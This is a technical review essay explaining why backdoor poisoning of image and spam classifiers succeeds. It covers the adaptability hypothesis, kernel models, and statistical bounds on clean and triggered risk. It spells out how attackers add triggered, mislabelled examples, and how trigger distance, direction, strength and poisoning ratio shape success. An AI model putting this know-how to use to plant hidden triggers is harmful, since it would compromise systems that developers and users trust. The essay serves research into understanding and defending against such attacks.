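# Why backdoor poisoning succeeds in deep networks: statistical and adaptability explanations

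## Backdoor poisoning and what has to be explained

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled "bird" or "truck". Training adjusts the model's parameters until its average error on those examples is small. Large training sets are expensive to collect and check, so developers often draw them from sources they cannot verify. A backdoor poisoning attack exploits this by adding doctored examples to the training set. The trained model classifies ordinary inputs correctly but gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

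*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of a spam filter. An attacker takes typical spam emails, adds an inconspicuous mark such as a special character, labels them "not spam" and gets them into the training data. The trained filter still catches ordinary spam, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything, but it lets through the attacker's spam when the mark is added.

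### The attack, step by step

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The attacker picks a small number of natural examples at random, adds the trigger to each, and changes all their labels to one target label. These examples go into the training set, and the victim trains as usual, minimising the average loss over all the data. Later the attacker adds the same trigger to a new input, and the model assigns it the target label.

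Three attacks on image classifiers recur throughout the literature, and the theories lean on them for illustration and testing.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced an attack of the same name that stamps a small patch on the image. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the patch was a few bright pixels, or in one version a single pixel, in the bottom right corner.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended attack, which faintly overlays a second picture on the whole image. If x is the original image, k the overlay and α the blending weight, the doctored image is αk + (1−α)x. One of the overlays used was a Hello Kitty cartoon.

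*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) adds no pattern to the image but bends it slightly, using one fixed, smooth distortion that people find hard to notice and networks learn easily.

These attacks are old for the field, but researchers still use them as reference cases. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), for instance, trains 200 backdoored networks with each of the three.

The original papers differ in how much control they give the attacker. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who hands the whole training job to a dishonest contractor, and in some runs they changed the step size and batch size to get training to converge. Nguyen and Tran also assumed full control of training, and used it to mix in correctly labelled images with random distortions, so that the network would learn the chosen distortion rather than pixel-level artefacts of warping. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker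 who knows neither the model nor the clean training set and can only add a few training examples.

The theories discussed here concern attackers who change only the training data. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) explicitly adopts this restriction, which excludes attackers who alter the loss function or edit the trained model's parameters. The restriction also makes the problem clearer, because the theories must explain how an unaltered training procedure produces a backdoor that an attacker with access to the parameters could install directly.

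### How researchers measure success

The attacker wants the model to give the target label when the trigger is present. The model must also stay as accurate on ordinary inputs as one trained on clean data, because otherwise the victim will notice and reject it.

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test inputs that the poisoned model classifies correctly. It means little without a baseline. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports a baseline of 93.65% for a common network architecture after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

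Attack success rate measures the latter. Turner and colleagues define it as the probability that the model gives the target label to a triggered test input, counting only inputs whose true label is something else. Without this exclusion, a clean model would score about 10% on ten equally common classes by correctly recognising images of the target class. Chen and colleagues, who worked on face recognition, also counted a prediction only if the model's confidence exceeded 0.85.

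The poisoning ratio ρ is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. Some attacks replace clean examples with poisoned ones and others add poisoned copies to the full set, so ρ here is always a share of the final training set. *BackdoorBench* tests ratios from 0.1% to 10% and finds that, without a defence, attack success mostly rises with the ratio.

In a clean-label attack, every doctored example looks correctly labelled to a human, so the attacker can tamper only with inputs that already belong to the target class. (Attacks that change labels are called "dirty-label", as in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).) Stamping a standard trigger on correctly labelled images hardly works. Turner and colleagues found that even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% attack success. Their explanation is that the trigger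 adds little for a network that can already recognise a bird as a bird. The attack became effective once they distorted the doctored images to make them hard to classify by their content. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally still need more poisoned data than dirty-label attacks and succeed less often.

That result suggests that the contradictory label, which looks like the attack's weak point, is a large part of why the network learns the trigger.

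### Why success is surprising

Backdoor poisoning succeeds in deep networks even though there are two reasons to expect it to fail. In a poisoned dataset, most trucks might have the label "truck", while a handful with a small mark in the corner have the label "bird". A learner that averages over similar examples should follow the correctly labeled majority and ignore the mark. A learner flexible enough to fit the odd labels might instead bend its decision boundary around them and start to misclassify ordinary trucks.

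Some evidence supports both expectations. Turner and colleagues note that bad examples tend to degrade a model only slightly, which is why developers tolerate messy data. Some older poisoning attacks did try to damage the model by planting outliers that force a worse decision boundary, but they tended to work only on simple models such as linear classifiers.

Backdoor attacks avoid both outcomes. Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on MNIST with all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned network, and in some cases slightly below it. The error on triggered digits, scored against the attacker's label, never exceeded 0.09%. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training data poisoned, Nguyen and Tran report 94.15% clean accuracy and a 99.55% attack success rate. The clean accuracy shows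 no sign of damage, though its small difference from the 93.65% baseline in *BackdoorBench* is not informative because the training set-ups differ.

The doctored examples can also be very few. Chen and colleagues added 115 blended images to a face-recognition set of around 600,000 images, and that could be enough for an attack success rate above 80%. (The ratio that the network saw was not exactly 115 in 600,000. They drew 90 images per person in every training pass, so it depended on how many genuine images the target person had.)

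An explanation of backdoor poisoning has to cover both the unchanged clean accuracy and the attack's success on images the network has never seen. Turner and colleagues say that expressive models can memorise outliers without losing performance on clean data, which would account for the unchanged clean accuracy. Memorisation alone does not account for the attack success rate, because a network could memorise the label "bird" for one marked truck without applying that label to any other marked image.

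### The formal setting

Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a form in which they can prove things about it. Each example is a pair (X, Y), where X is a vector and Y is a label, 0 or 1. X can be the raw input or the features that a network extracts from it. The attacker's target label is 0. Each training example has probability ρ of being a doctored one, and doctoring turns (X, Y) into (X + η, 0): the attacker adds the same fixed vector η to the input and sets the label to 0, whatever it was before. The victim therefore trains on data from a mixture,

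poisoned distribution = (1−ρ) · clean distribution + ρ · triggered distribution.

The fixed vector η is an idealisation, and the three attacks fit it to different degrees. BadNets fits on MNIST because the corner of a digit image is always dark, so replacing those pixels amounts to adding a constant. On ordinary photographs the corner varies, so the same patch shifts each image differently. Blended adds α(k − x) to each image x, so its shift also depends on the image. WaNet moves pixels around and has no constant η in pixel space. Wang and colleagues' experiments with WaNet therefore test whether the theory's conclusions hold when its central assumption fails.

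The label probability function gives the true probability that an input x has label 1. Write it f_clean(x) for clean data. If f_clean(x) = 0.9, then nine in ten inputs like x have label 1, and the best possible classifier predicts 1, as it does wherever the function exceeds one half. For triggered data the function is 0 everywhere, since the attacker gives all of them label 0. For the poisoned mixture, Bayes' theorem gives

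f_pois(x) = f_clean(x) · (1−ρ)d(x) / [(1−ρ)d(x) + ρ d(x−η)],

where d(x) is the density of clean inputs at x, and d(x−η) is therefore the density of triggered inputs at the same place. A learner with unlimited poisoned data would, if all went well, converge on f_pois. The theory has to establish how far this function lies from f_clean where clean inputs fall, and how close it comes to 0 where triggered inputs fall.

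If η is zero, the trigger changes nothing and the formula reduces to f_pois(x) = (1−ρ) f_clean(x), which gives the two pessimistic expectations above. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, an input that certainly has label 1 drops from 1 to 0.95 and is still classified as 1. The prediction changes only for inputs with f_clean between 0.50 and about 0.53. Above a ratio of 50%, f_pois is below one half everywhere, so the classifier outputs 0 for every input. The intuition about averaging is therefore correct when poisoned examples lie among the clean ones. A real trigger moves them, so the balance at each point depends on how densely clean and triggered inputs lie there.

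Statistical risk measures how far a trained model falls short of this ideal. It is the loss, such as the squared difference, between the model's predicted probability and the true label probability, averaged over inputs from a given distribution and over the random training sets the learner might have received. Wang and colleagues compute it for the poisoned model on clean data and on triggered data, and an attack succeeds, roughly, when both risks are about as small as a clean model's risk on clean data. These risks differ from the measured rates because accuracy comes from one trained model on one test set, and because attack success rate leaves out inputs whose true label was already 0, which the theory's triggered distribution includes.

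The kernel smoother is the simplest learner on which to see all this at work. To predict at a point x, it averages the training labels and gives nearby points more weight:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ K((Xᵢ − x)/h) · Yᵢ / Σᵢ K((Xᵢ − x)/h).

Here K is a function that decreases with distance, commonly a Gaussian, and h is the bandwidth, which sets what counts as near. With a Gaussian K, a training point one bandwidth away from x has about 61% of the weight of a point at x itself, and a point three bandwidths away has about 1%. A kernel smoother is a poor choice for recognising photographs, but it is useful here because we can read the influence of every poisoned example directly from the formula, which we cannot do for a deep network. Experiments are needed to test whether conclusions drawn from kernel smoothers also hold for deep networks.

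Manoj and Blum study a related but different setting. They assume that some classifier available to the learner labels all clean data perfectly, that the doctored examples come only from the class opposite the target, and that the learner picks a classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training set. Their trigger can be any modification that leaves an input's true label unchanged, including the fixed shift. Wang and colleagues allow noisy labels but require a constant trigger. They outline how to extend their method to more than two classes and to clean-label attacks, but do not work out the details.

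Five factors come out of these accounts:

- The distance between clean and triggered data. The adaptability hypothesis of Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, holds that in an effective attack the added data barely change predictions on the original data, provided the two lie far apart.
- The direction of the trigger, relative to the directions in which clean data vary a lot or a little.
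- The strength of the trigger, which in the theory is the length of η.
- The number of poisoned examples. The count and the ratio can come apart: in Manoj and Blum's setting the poisoned share can become vanishingly small as long as there are enough poisoned examples in absolute terms.
- The model. Manoj and Blum show that for some combinations of model class and data no backdoor attack of their kind can succeed.

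These are not independent. A trigger's direction and strength, relative to the spread of the clean data, determine how far the triggered data are from the clean data, so it makes sense to start with distance.

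## Why predictions on clean data barely change: the adaptability hypothesis

Distance matters first for clean accuracy. The flexibility of neural networks explains little here, although Turner and colleagues invoke it and *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) reports it as the common view. Many different functions fit the same training labels, and some of them misclassify new, unmarked images. It is still unclear why training finds a function that the doctored examples barely change on other inputs.

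### The claim

Xian and colleagues hypothesize, in effect, that the influence of added data fades with distance. They arrived at this through a theoretical study of classical kernel-based models, which include the kernel smoother. To corroborate it, they then ran experiments on benchmark image datasets, using state-of-the-art attacks on deep networks.

Later papers summarise the hypothesis in different ways. Wang and colleagues, the same seven authors in a different order, treat it as a condition on the attack. A good attack should not change the predicted values much, so the triggered data should lie far from the clean data "in a probability sense". Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat it as a condition on the learner, in which the attack can succeed if the set of functions the learner can choose from is "adaptive"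 to the poisoned distribution. This makes adaptability sufficient for success, which is too strong if "adaptive" means only that predictions on clean data barely change, as a small example below shows.

The phrase "in a probability sense" refers to how often a clean input falls where triggered inputs lie. The distance between the centres of the two groups can mislead because overlap also depends on how spread out each group is. Two clouds of points with centres ten units apart overlap heavily if each is twenty units wide, while two clouds with centres one unit apart hardly overlap if each is a tenth of a unit wide.

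### A worked example

Suppose a kernel smoother with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 outputs a score that estimates the probability of label 1. Its training set has 100 clean points with label 1, all at one location, and 5 poisoned points with label 0, all at another location a distance D away. We test it on a clean query at distance 1 from the clean points and a triggered query at distance 1 from the poisoned points. Each query is at distance D from the opposite group.

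A training point at distance 1 has weight exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607, and a point at distance D has weight exp(−D²/2). The scores are

clean query: 100 · 0.607 / (100 · 0.607 + 5 · exp(−D²/2)),

triggered query: 100 · exp(−D²/2) / (100 · exp(−D²/2) + 5 · 0.607).

*AEVA* (2021), a paper on detecting backdoors, also uses a single weighted average with one sum over the original examples and one over the backdoored ones.

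With D = 4, each point in the opposite group has a weight of 0.00034, so the five poisoned points barely affect the clean query, which scores 0.99997. At the triggered query, the 100 clean points have a combined weight of 0.034, against 3.03 for the poisoned points, so the score is 0.011 and the smoother predicts the attacker's label.

With D = 2, the weight per point rises to 0.135. The clean query still scores 0.989. But at the triggered query, the 100 clean points now have a combined weight of 13.5, against the same 3.03. The score there is 0.82, so the smoother predicts 1 and the attack fails.

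| Distance D between the groups | Score of the clean query | Score of the triggered query | Does the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99997 | 0.011 | yes |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.27 | yes |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.82 | no |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.952 | no |

The clean query's score is nearly the same in every row. In this example, its prediction would not change at any distance, since the score would be 0.92 even if the poisoned points lay exactly on top of it. The triggered query's prediction changes at D ≈ 2.64. Unchanged clean predictions are necessary for a backdoor to succeed, but they are not sufficient.

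The imbalance between the groups produces this asymmetry. When the groups are far apart, the shift in the clean score is roughly 5/100 times the ratio of far weight to near weight, and the error in the triggered score is roughly 100/5 times the same ratio, or about 400 times as large. A smaller poisoning ratio therefore makes it easier to preserve clean predictions but harder to control triggered ones. At least for a learner that averages, a theory that covers only clean predictions explains only what a small poisoning ratio already makes easy.

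Distance here is measured in bandwidths, so whether the clean data are "distant" from the triggered data depends on the learner as well as on the trigger. If we keep the data in the D = 4 case fixed and double the bandwidth to 2, the triggered score rises from 0.011 to 0.75 and the attack fails.

### Fitting instead of averaging

Deep networks usually train until they fit their training labels closely, and a smoother never does that. Kernel ridge regression is closer to the network in this respect. It predicts

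f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + nλI)⁻¹ y,

where k(x, xᵢ) measures the similarity between two inputs, K is the matrix of similarities among the n training points, y is the vector of labels and λ is a penalty that stops the function from chasing every label. The weights αᵢ are whatever best fits the labels under that penalty, so a point that the function would otherwise get wrong can receive a large weight.

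Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, uses this model to work out how much a cluster of duplicated mislabelled points moves a prediction. Suppose m poisoned examples sit at nearly the same place ζ and all have the label y_t. Let x₀ be a triggered test input, and write c = nλ. If the cluster is tight and interactions with the clean data are negligible at x₀, the prediction changes by

Δf(x₀) = k(x₀, ζ) · y_t · m / (c + k(ζ, ζ) m).

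The score here is best read as a score for the target class, with poisoned points at 1 and clean points of other classes at 0. (If the target were coded as 0, the formula would give no change at all, because the function already returns to 0 far from the data.)

The formula has three factors: the similarity of the test input to the poisoned cluster, the attacker's label, and a gain that depends on the number of poisoned examples, m. The gain grows in proportion to m when m is small and levels off when m is large, where Δf approaches k(x₀, ζ) y_t / k(ζ, ζ). With a Gaussian kernel, k(ζ, ζ) is 1. If c is also 1, one poisoned example achieves half of the maximum effect, five achieve 83%, and twenty achieve 95%. Since c = nλ, the gain also equals ρ/(λ + ρ), where ρ is the poisoning ratio. With λ = 0.001, a poisoning ratio of 1% achieves 91% of the maximum effect.

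The closed form gives the size of the effect at the trigger, which the adaptability hypothesis leaves out. It also covers clean inputs, at least approximately. At a clean input four bandwidths from the cluster, the similarity is 0.0003, so the prediction there can change by at most 0.0003 however many poisoned examples there are. But the closed form depends on Granziol's assumption that the clean data hardly interact with the poison at x₀. This amounts to assuming that the two are far apart as the kernel measures it, which is the separation that Xian and colleagues require.

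To check how much this matters, we can solve the two-group example exactly with kernel ridge regression, using the same Gaussian kernel and c = 1. At D = 2, where the attack failed on the smoother, the triggered query now scores 0.50 for the target class and 0.07 for its original class, so the attack succeeds. The clean query scores 0.05 for the target class and 0.59 for its own, so it keeps its label. Granziol's formula, which ignores the clean points, gives a target score of 0.505 for the triggered query, compared with the exact value of 0.498.

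In a smoother, a poisoned point and a clean point at the same distance have equal weight, so the 100 clean points outweigh the five poisoned ones. Ridge regression would make a large error on the poisoned points if it followed the clean majority, so it raises their weights until that error shrinks. A heavy penalty prevents this. With c = 100, the triggered query scores 0.03 for the target class and 0.07 for the original one, so the attack fails, as it does with the smoother.

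So the failure at two bandwidths comes from averaging, not from kernel methods in general. A learner that fits its training labels needs less separation between clean and triggered data, which is consistent with faint triggers working on deep networks.

Granziol's formula also gives the squared gradient of the prediction at the triggered input, (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)², where r is the distance from that input to the poisoned cluster, ℓ is the kernel's length scale, and Δf is the change in the prediction. When r is much smaller than ℓ, which Granziol calls the near-clone regime, the prediction changes by nearly the maximum amount, but the function is almost flat around the triggered input. At r = ℓ/10, the change is within half a percent of its maximum, and the squared gradient is only a hundredth of what it would be at r = ℓ for the same Δf.

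This gives a reason for the main finding of *Backdoor Smoothing*, that a backdoored network's decision function is smoother around triggered samples. A network that had memorised isolated bad labels should have sharp spikes around them. Granziol's tests on deep networks are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, the trigger began to control a 110-layer residual network's predictions at lower poisoning ratios than those at which it showed up in the network's input curvature, meaning the directions in which the loss bends most as the input changes.

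### When distance makes things worse

The smoother and the Gaussian kernel are both local, meaning that a training point has little influence on predictions far from it. The hypothesis fails for some learners, such as least squares.

A straight line fit to 50 clean points at −1 with label 0 and 50 at +1 with label 1 predicts both labels exactly. Adding five points with label 0 at +4 tilts the line, so it predicts 0.66 at +1, which is still on the right side of one half. If the five points are at +20 instead, the prediction at +1 drops to 0.48, and the model misclassifies half of the clean data. The damage is greater because points farther away have more leverage on the line. Older poisoning attacks that planted outliers to spoil linear classifiers relied on this kind of effect.

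A linear model can fit the poisoned points without changing its clean predictions if it has a spare direction. Suppose we put the five poisoned points back at +1 and give every point a second coordinate, which is 0 for all clean points and some nonzero value for the poisoned ones. The model can now set a weight on the second coordinate that brings the poisoned predictions down to 0 and leaves the clean predictions unchanged. Any nonzero value works. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (2025) proves more generally that if the clean data have no extent in some direction and the attacker uses that direction for a single poisoned example, the clean and poisoned linear models agree on every clean input.

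Granziol shows something close to this on MNIST. The trigger was a four-pixel square in the lower right corner, at a poisoning ratio of 10%, and the model was a linear regression onto the digit labels (85% accurate, where logistic regression reaches about 90%). Standard algebra for adding one variable to a regression gives the trigger's weight and the correction to all the other weights:

β_new = x_newᵀe / (x_newᵀ M_X x_new),

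β_old′ = β̂ − (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀx_new β_new.

Here X holds the ordinary features, β̂ is the fit to the poisoned labels without the trigger feature, e is the residual of that fit, x_new records the trigger feature for each training example, and M_X removes the part of x_new that the ordinary features predict. The trigger therefore accounts for the part of the labels that the ordinary features cannot explain. The other weights shift only to the extent that the ordinary features predict whether the trigger is present.

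The weights from this formula almost perfectly matched those from retraining the model from scratch. In both cases, the difference from an unpoisoned model's weights lined up with the trigger. Clean digits are dark in the trigger's corner, so this difference barely affects their predictions. Clean accuracy still fell slowly as the poisoning ratio rose.

### From kernels to deep networks

Results about kernels are usually applied to networks through the neural tangent kernel, a similarity measure computed from how a network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. In the limit of very wide layers, training the network is equivalent to regression with this kernel. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* shows that kernel predictions closely approximate a trained fully connected network and attributes the remaining gap to finite width. The theory also extends to convolutional networks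 and networks with attention. Evidence suggests that the approximation captures backdoors in particular. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* reports that poisoned examples chosen using the kernel reached 90% attack success on real networks with a tenth of the usual number of poisoned examples, and it traces a vulnerability of overparameterised networks to the kernel's shape.

This makes it reasonable to expect kernel results to be informative about networks, but it does not show that the neural tangent kernel is local as a Gaussian kernel is. The straight-line example shows how important that locality is.

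Li and Liu follow the training of a small convolutional network directly, without using kernels. In their model an image is a set of patches. One patch contains a feature that reveals the class, and in a poisoned image another patch contains the trigger. Each poisoned example pushes the network's weights along the direction of the trigger and, because its label is wrong, backwards along the direction of the class feature.

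The backward push is harmful but small when few examples are poisoned. The push towards the trigger has little or no effect on the ordinary features if the trigger is orthogonal, or nearly orthogonal, to them. By Li and Liu's formula, poisoning multiplies the time the network needs to learn the ordinary features by 1/(1−ρ), where ρ is the poisoning ratio, so a ratio of 5% adds about 5%. The formula omits the backward push, which Li and Liu treat as negligible. Including it would raise the delay to about 11%, which is still minor if the network trains long enough.

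The result holds for noise-free images and a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained, so the setting is far from a modern classifier. It still provides a mechanism, which is more like the spare direction in the linear model than the fading influence of the Gaussian kernel. Clean predictions barely change because of the angle between the trigger and the features and the small number of poisoned examples, and distance itself plays no role.

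Distance is also harder to define in a deep network because the network learns its own representation of the data. Granziol examined this on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 1% by projecting images onto their main directions of variation. In pixel space, the poisoned images of one class were indistinguishable from clean images of that class. In the features just before the final layer, they had moved towards the mean of the target class, and triggered images from all nine other classes occupied one compact region. Granziol connects this to neural collapse, the tendency of networks trained to near-zero error to cluster each class's features tightly around a single mean. A poisoned image has the target label, so training moves its features towards those of the target class.

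The hypothesis needs a qualification, because triggered images only need to be far from clean data with a different label. In feature space they end up close to clean images of the target class, which is harmless because both have the same label. This may also explain an apparent counterexample. Wang and colleagues describe a line of attacks designed to shrink the separation between clean and triggered data inside the network, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. But triggered images can be close to the target class and still be far from the classes they came from.

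The feature experiments support the picture of poisoned and triggered images as near clones, but Granziol's kernel model cannot explain how they became so. Kernel ridge regression uses a fixed similarity measure, whereas neural collapse happens when a network changes its features. Granziol also notes that the effect of the remaining spread in the features on the theory is unquantified.

A similar caution applies to the paper's proposed defence, a training penalty on large input gradients. In the experiments, the penalty lowered attack success but always reduced test accuracy. For exponential kernels, the paper shows that the penalty acts like a longer length scale, and it concludes that the near-clone condition, r much smaller than ℓ, becomes harder to satisfy. That seems backwards, since a longer ℓ makes the condition easier to satisfy. The kernel smoother suggests a better explanation,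 which is that a wider kernel gives the clean majority more weight at the triggered input. For example, doubling the bandwidth raised the triggered score from 0.011 to 0.75.

### Explanation or restatement

An obvious objection to the hypothesis is that it is circular. An effective attack is by definition one that preserves clean accuracy, so saying that clean predictions barely change under an effective attack repeats the definition without explaining the attack.

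The best argument that the adaptability hypothesis is more than a definition is that its claim about learners, that predictions move little if the added data are distant, could be false. It is false for the straight line, where moving the poisoned points from +4 to +20 ruined the clean predictions. It holds for the smoother and the Gaussian kernel, for a reason we can see in the formula. Unlike a definition, it also connects the separation between two groups of data to the behavior of the trained model. It predicts that an attack whose triggered data lie among clean data with other labels should either damage clean accuracy or fail, which an experiment can check. Xian's later doctoral thesis, *Backdoors in contemporary artificial intelligence* (2025), presents the theoretical work as showing that attacks are more effective when triggers follow certain patterns, which can also be tested.

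I think the reply succeeds for kernels but only partly for deep networks, because for deep networks we have to choose the space in which to measure distance. In the features of the poisoned network, triggered images may be far from clean images of their original class simply because training on the poisoned data separated them. A large distance would then be a result of the backdoor's success, and the hypothesis would again come close to restating that the attack worked. A fair test has to use a space fixed before the poison can affect it, such as the features of a network trained on clean data, and check whether distance there predicts which attacks succeed.

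Even a clear result from such a test would not explain how the model behaves on triggered inputs. Wang and colleagues say that this line of work, including their own earlier paper, does not quantify how effective a given attack is. The hypothesis puts no numbers on "small" and "distant", and it does not predict how often triggered inputs get the attacker's label. Their statistical theory replaces both words with explicit bounds on the risks for clean and triggered inputs.

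## How the errors on clean and triggered data are bounded

Wang and colleagues prove bounds that hold for any training-set size and any learning algorithm, because the bounds depend on the algorithm only through how well it learns the data it receives.

### When an attack counts as successful

The rough criterion for success given earlier has an exact form. Write r_clean and r_trig for a model's risk on clean and on triggered inputs, f̂_pois for the poisoned model, and f̂_clean for a model that the same algorithm trains on clean data. An attack is successful if

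max{ r_clean(f̂_pois), r_trig(f̂_pois) } ≲ r_clean(f̂_clean).

The symbol ≲ means that the ratio of the left side to the right stays below some constant as the training set grows. The poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered data therefore shrink at least as fast as the error of an unpoisoned model.

A small enough risk on triggered inputs guarantees a high attack success rate. Under absolute loss, the absolute difference between the predicted and true probability, this risk r_trig equals the model's average output, because the attacker wants an output of 0. The model assigns label 1 only if its output exceeds one half, which can happen for at most a fraction 2·r_trig of triggered inputs. Attack success rate counts only inputs whose true label is 1, so if half of all inputs have that label, the attack fails on at most a fraction 4·r_trig of them. A triggered risk of 0.05 guarantees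 a success rate of at least 80%, averaged over training sets, but the bound gives no guarantee at a risk of 0.25.

### Two sources of error

Some notation is needed for the next step. Let λ be the share of clean inputs with label 1 (not the ridge penalty of the previous section). Let ν₁ and ν₀ be the densities of clean inputs with label 1 and label 0, and m₁ and m₀ their means. The density of all clean inputs is then d(x) = λν₁(x) + (1−λ)ν₀(x). With λν₁(x) in place of f_clean(x)d(x), the earlier formula for the poisoned label probability becomes

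f_pois(x) = (1−ρ)λν₁(x) / [(1−ρ)d(x) + ρd(x−η)].

Only clean examples can have label 1, so only they contribute to the numerator. The denominator, d_pois(x), is the density of all examples in the poisoned training set, both clean and triggered.

Equivalently, f_pois(x) = f_clean(x)·(1 − w(x)), where w(x) = ρd(x−η)/d_pois(x) is the probability that a training input at x is triggered. The poisoned function is therefore close to the clean one where triggered inputs are rare and w is near 0, and close to the attacker's label where they dominate and w is near 1.

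The poisoned model f̂_pois can be wrong on a clean input in two ways. It may estimate f_pois poorly, which is the ordinary error of learning from limited data. Or f_pois may itself differ from f_clean at that input, and more data will not reduce that difference. The proof of the upper bound starts by adding these two errors.

The second error measures overlap. At a clean input it equals f_clean(x)·w(x), and at a triggered input, where the answer should be 0, it equals f_clean(x)·(1 − w(x)). Averaging over each kind of input gives

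overlap error on clean inputs = ρV, overlap error on triggered inputs = (1−ρ)V,

with V = λ ∫ ν₁(x) d(x−η) / d_pois(x) dx.

V is large only if triggered inputs and clean inputs with label 1 are both common in the same regions. With no trigger, V equals λ. If the two groups do not overlap, V is zero. Clean inputs that already have the attacker's label do not affect V, which agrees with the earlier finding that triggered images can be close to the target class without harm.

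Both of the attacker's goals therefore depend on the same integral. The overlap error is (1−ρ)/ρ times as large on triggered inputs as on clean inputs, or 19 times at a poisoning ratio of 5%, so the imbalance seen in the kernel smoother also occurs for a learner with unlimited data.

The bound on the learning error also differs between clean and triggered inputs. Let r_pois be the model's risk on the poisoned distribution it was trained on, measured against f_pois. Clean inputs make up a share 1−ρ of that distribution, so the learning error on them is at most r_pois/(1−ρ). Triggered inputs make up only a share ρ, so the learning error on them can reach r_pois/ρ.

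The bound with the factor 1/ρ is sometimes close to the actual error, because a model can have low average error and still be wrong on nearly all triggered inputs. In the smoother example with groups two bandwidths apart, the clean query scored 0.989 and the triggered query 0.82. If these queries represent their groups of 100 and 5, the average error on the poisoned distribution is only about 0.049. Dividing by ρ = 5/105 gives a bound of 1.04 on the triggered error, which is actually 0.82. Each group is a single point, so V is zero and all of the error is learning error.

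### The upper and lower bounds

V is hard to compute for most distributions, so Wang and colleagues bound it with a simpler quantity. Let h_i(r) be the probability that a clean input with label i lies at least r away from its class mean, measured along the direction of the trigger.

The argument divides the input space into a slab and the region outside it. The slab is centred on m₁, perpendicular to the trigger, and extends half the trigger's length to either side. Few clean inputs with label 1 fall outside the slab, because they would have to be far out in the tail. Few triggered inputs fall inside it, because the trigger moves every input by its full length, so any that end up inside must have started in the tail on the opposite side. So at least one of the two groups is rare in each region.

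The result is Theorem 1. If ‖η‖ ≥ 4cos(η, m₁−m₀)·‖m₁−m₀‖, then

r_clean(f̂_pois) ≤ r_pois/(1−ρ) + C/(1−ρ)^α · [max_i h_i(‖η‖/4)]^α,

r_trig(f̂_pois) ≤ r_pois/ρ + C/ρ^α · [max_i h_i(‖η‖/4)]^α.

Here ‖η‖ is the trigger's strength, and cos(η, m₁−m₀) is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the line from the mean of class 0 to the mean of class 1. C and α come from the assumption that the loss changes by at most C·t^α when a prediction or a target moves by t. Absolute loss satisfies this with C = 1 and α = 1, and squared loss with C = 2 and α = 1. The loss that counts classification errors does not satisfy it, because that loss jumps when the prediction crosses one half.

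Theorem 2 gives a floor. It needs the loss to grow at least like a constant times t^β, with β = 1 for absolute loss and β = 2 for squared loss. It also needs a new quantity, g₁(c), the lowest density of clean inputs with label 1 anywhere in a ball of radius c around the point m₁ − η. If the trigger is longer than 2c, then

r_clean(f̂_pois) ≥ ρ^β C₁ g₁(c)^β − C₂ r_pois^(α/β),

r_trig(f̂_pois) ≥ (1−ρ)^β C₁ g₁(c)^β − C₂ r_pois^(α/β),

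where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The point m₁ − η looks odd until we ask where its inhabitants go. An input there lands on m₁ when the attacker adds the trigger, in the thick of the clean inputs with label 1. If many inputs start near m₁ − η, many triggered inputs end up where the clean data give strong evidence for the opposite label, and no learner can get both right.

Wang and colleagues state that C₂ depends only on the clean data and c. In the line for triggered data, it should also depend on ρ, because the learning error there can be 1/ρ times as large. This changes none of their conclusions when ρ is fixed.

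They also assume that the density of each class never rises along a straight line away from its mean. Gaussian and Student-t distributions satisfy this assumption, and they say it need only hold far from the mean. Neither the slab argument nor the proof of the floor seems to use it. They use it in the interpretation, to support the claim that a longer trigger makes a better attack.

That claim is about the bounds, and the risks themselves need not follow. The overlap terms fall as the trigger gets longer, but r_pois also depends on the trigger, and the theorems leave it unspecified. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies a classifier in high dimensions and finds that the learned direction aligns most closely with the trigger at a finite trigger strength, beyond which the alignment decays. According to its analysis, very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify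 that the loss stops pushing the model towards the trigger. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because the effect would appear as learning error.

### Which way the trigger points

The condition in Theorem 1 sets a minimum strength for triggers that point from the target class towards the other class. If the class means are 6 apart and the trigger points directly from m₀ to m₁, its strength must be at least 24 for the theorem to apply. At 45 degrees to that line, the minimum is about 17. At a right angle the cosine is zero, so any strength satisfies the condition.

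Wang and colleagues use these means in a simulation and test strengths of 1, 3 and 5. The upper bound therefore does not apply to their runs at 0 and 45 degrees.

A short trigger in the wrong direction weakens the attack because it moves inputs of one class onto the other. Suppose η = m₁ − m₀, the two classes are equally common and have the same shape, and the poisoning ratio is 5%. Triggered inputs from class 0 then land on the clean inputs of class 1, which outnumber them 19 to 1. f_pois is about 0.95 there, so a good learner predicts label 1 for these triggered inputs, and the attack fails on half of the triggered distribution.

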